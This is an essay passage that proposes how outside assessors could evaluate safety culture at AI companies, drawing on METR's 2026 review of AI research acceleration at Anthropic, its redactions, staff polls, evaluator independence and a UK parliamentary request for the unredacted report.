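METR's visit used roughly 27 person-weeks, and a culture assessment of similar size seems feasible. Sixty interviews would take about four and a half person-weeks if each took three hours to conduct and write up. That would leave time for a survey and several traces, though probably not for a long period of observation like Silbey's.

Access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and a higher figure described as plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe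 from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A culture assessor could similarly compare, for example, a public promise about testing with the instructions product staff received.

METR also had evidence that employees' impressions can be misleading. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the polls measured employees' speed rather than the progress of the company's models, but a reader who saw only the polls might expect far more than a doubling. A climate survey could have the same weakness if employees say they feel careful but nobody checks how they handled a particular test.

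Employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the largest cause. This disagreement made it harder for METR to estimate a rate. A culture assessor would need to report who disagreed and what jobs they did.

Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

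According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. This omission matters especially for safety culture because how a company divides scarce resources is among the best evidence of its priorities, as the dispute over OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team showed. The cancellation left outsiders without a figure that would have been harder to shape than survey answers, though it does not prove that Anthropic had something to hide. If assessors publish their list of planned checks before they start, everyone can see which ones they did not complete.

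Companies have less reason to redact most findings about culture. Knowing that 35 percent of product staff would delay a release does not help a competitor train a model. A traced warning might reveal a security weakness, but the assessor could publish the warning's route and timing without the technical details. The company and the assessor should agree beforehand which results the company cannot remove, such as response rates, differences between functions and the number of warnings that got lost. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

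Employees also need protection to speak honestly. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said contact with outside organizations had been part of their jobs. People who remember that case may hesitate to tell an assessor about a security problem. A written rule that interviews with the assessor never count as leaks would help, provided the company's security staff accept it.

The assessor must also be independent of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. METR accepted no payment for its work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. A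 culture assessor would be under more pressure to avoid criticism, because the findings might embarrass the executives who decide whether to invite the assessor back. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees later received longer-term access, with company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test of culture would involve giving staff at several companies the same hypothetical cases every year. Assessors would still need to change some cases so that managers could not teach employees the expected answers.

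The redactions in METR's report have since led to a political dispute. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

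Confidential disclosure would let a second group check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, though the public would still have to take those conclusions on trust. A similar arrangement could work well for culture assessments. A regulator could see the answers of a six-person team that controls a model's internet access, even if the team is too small for the assessor to publish its results without revealing how individual members answered.
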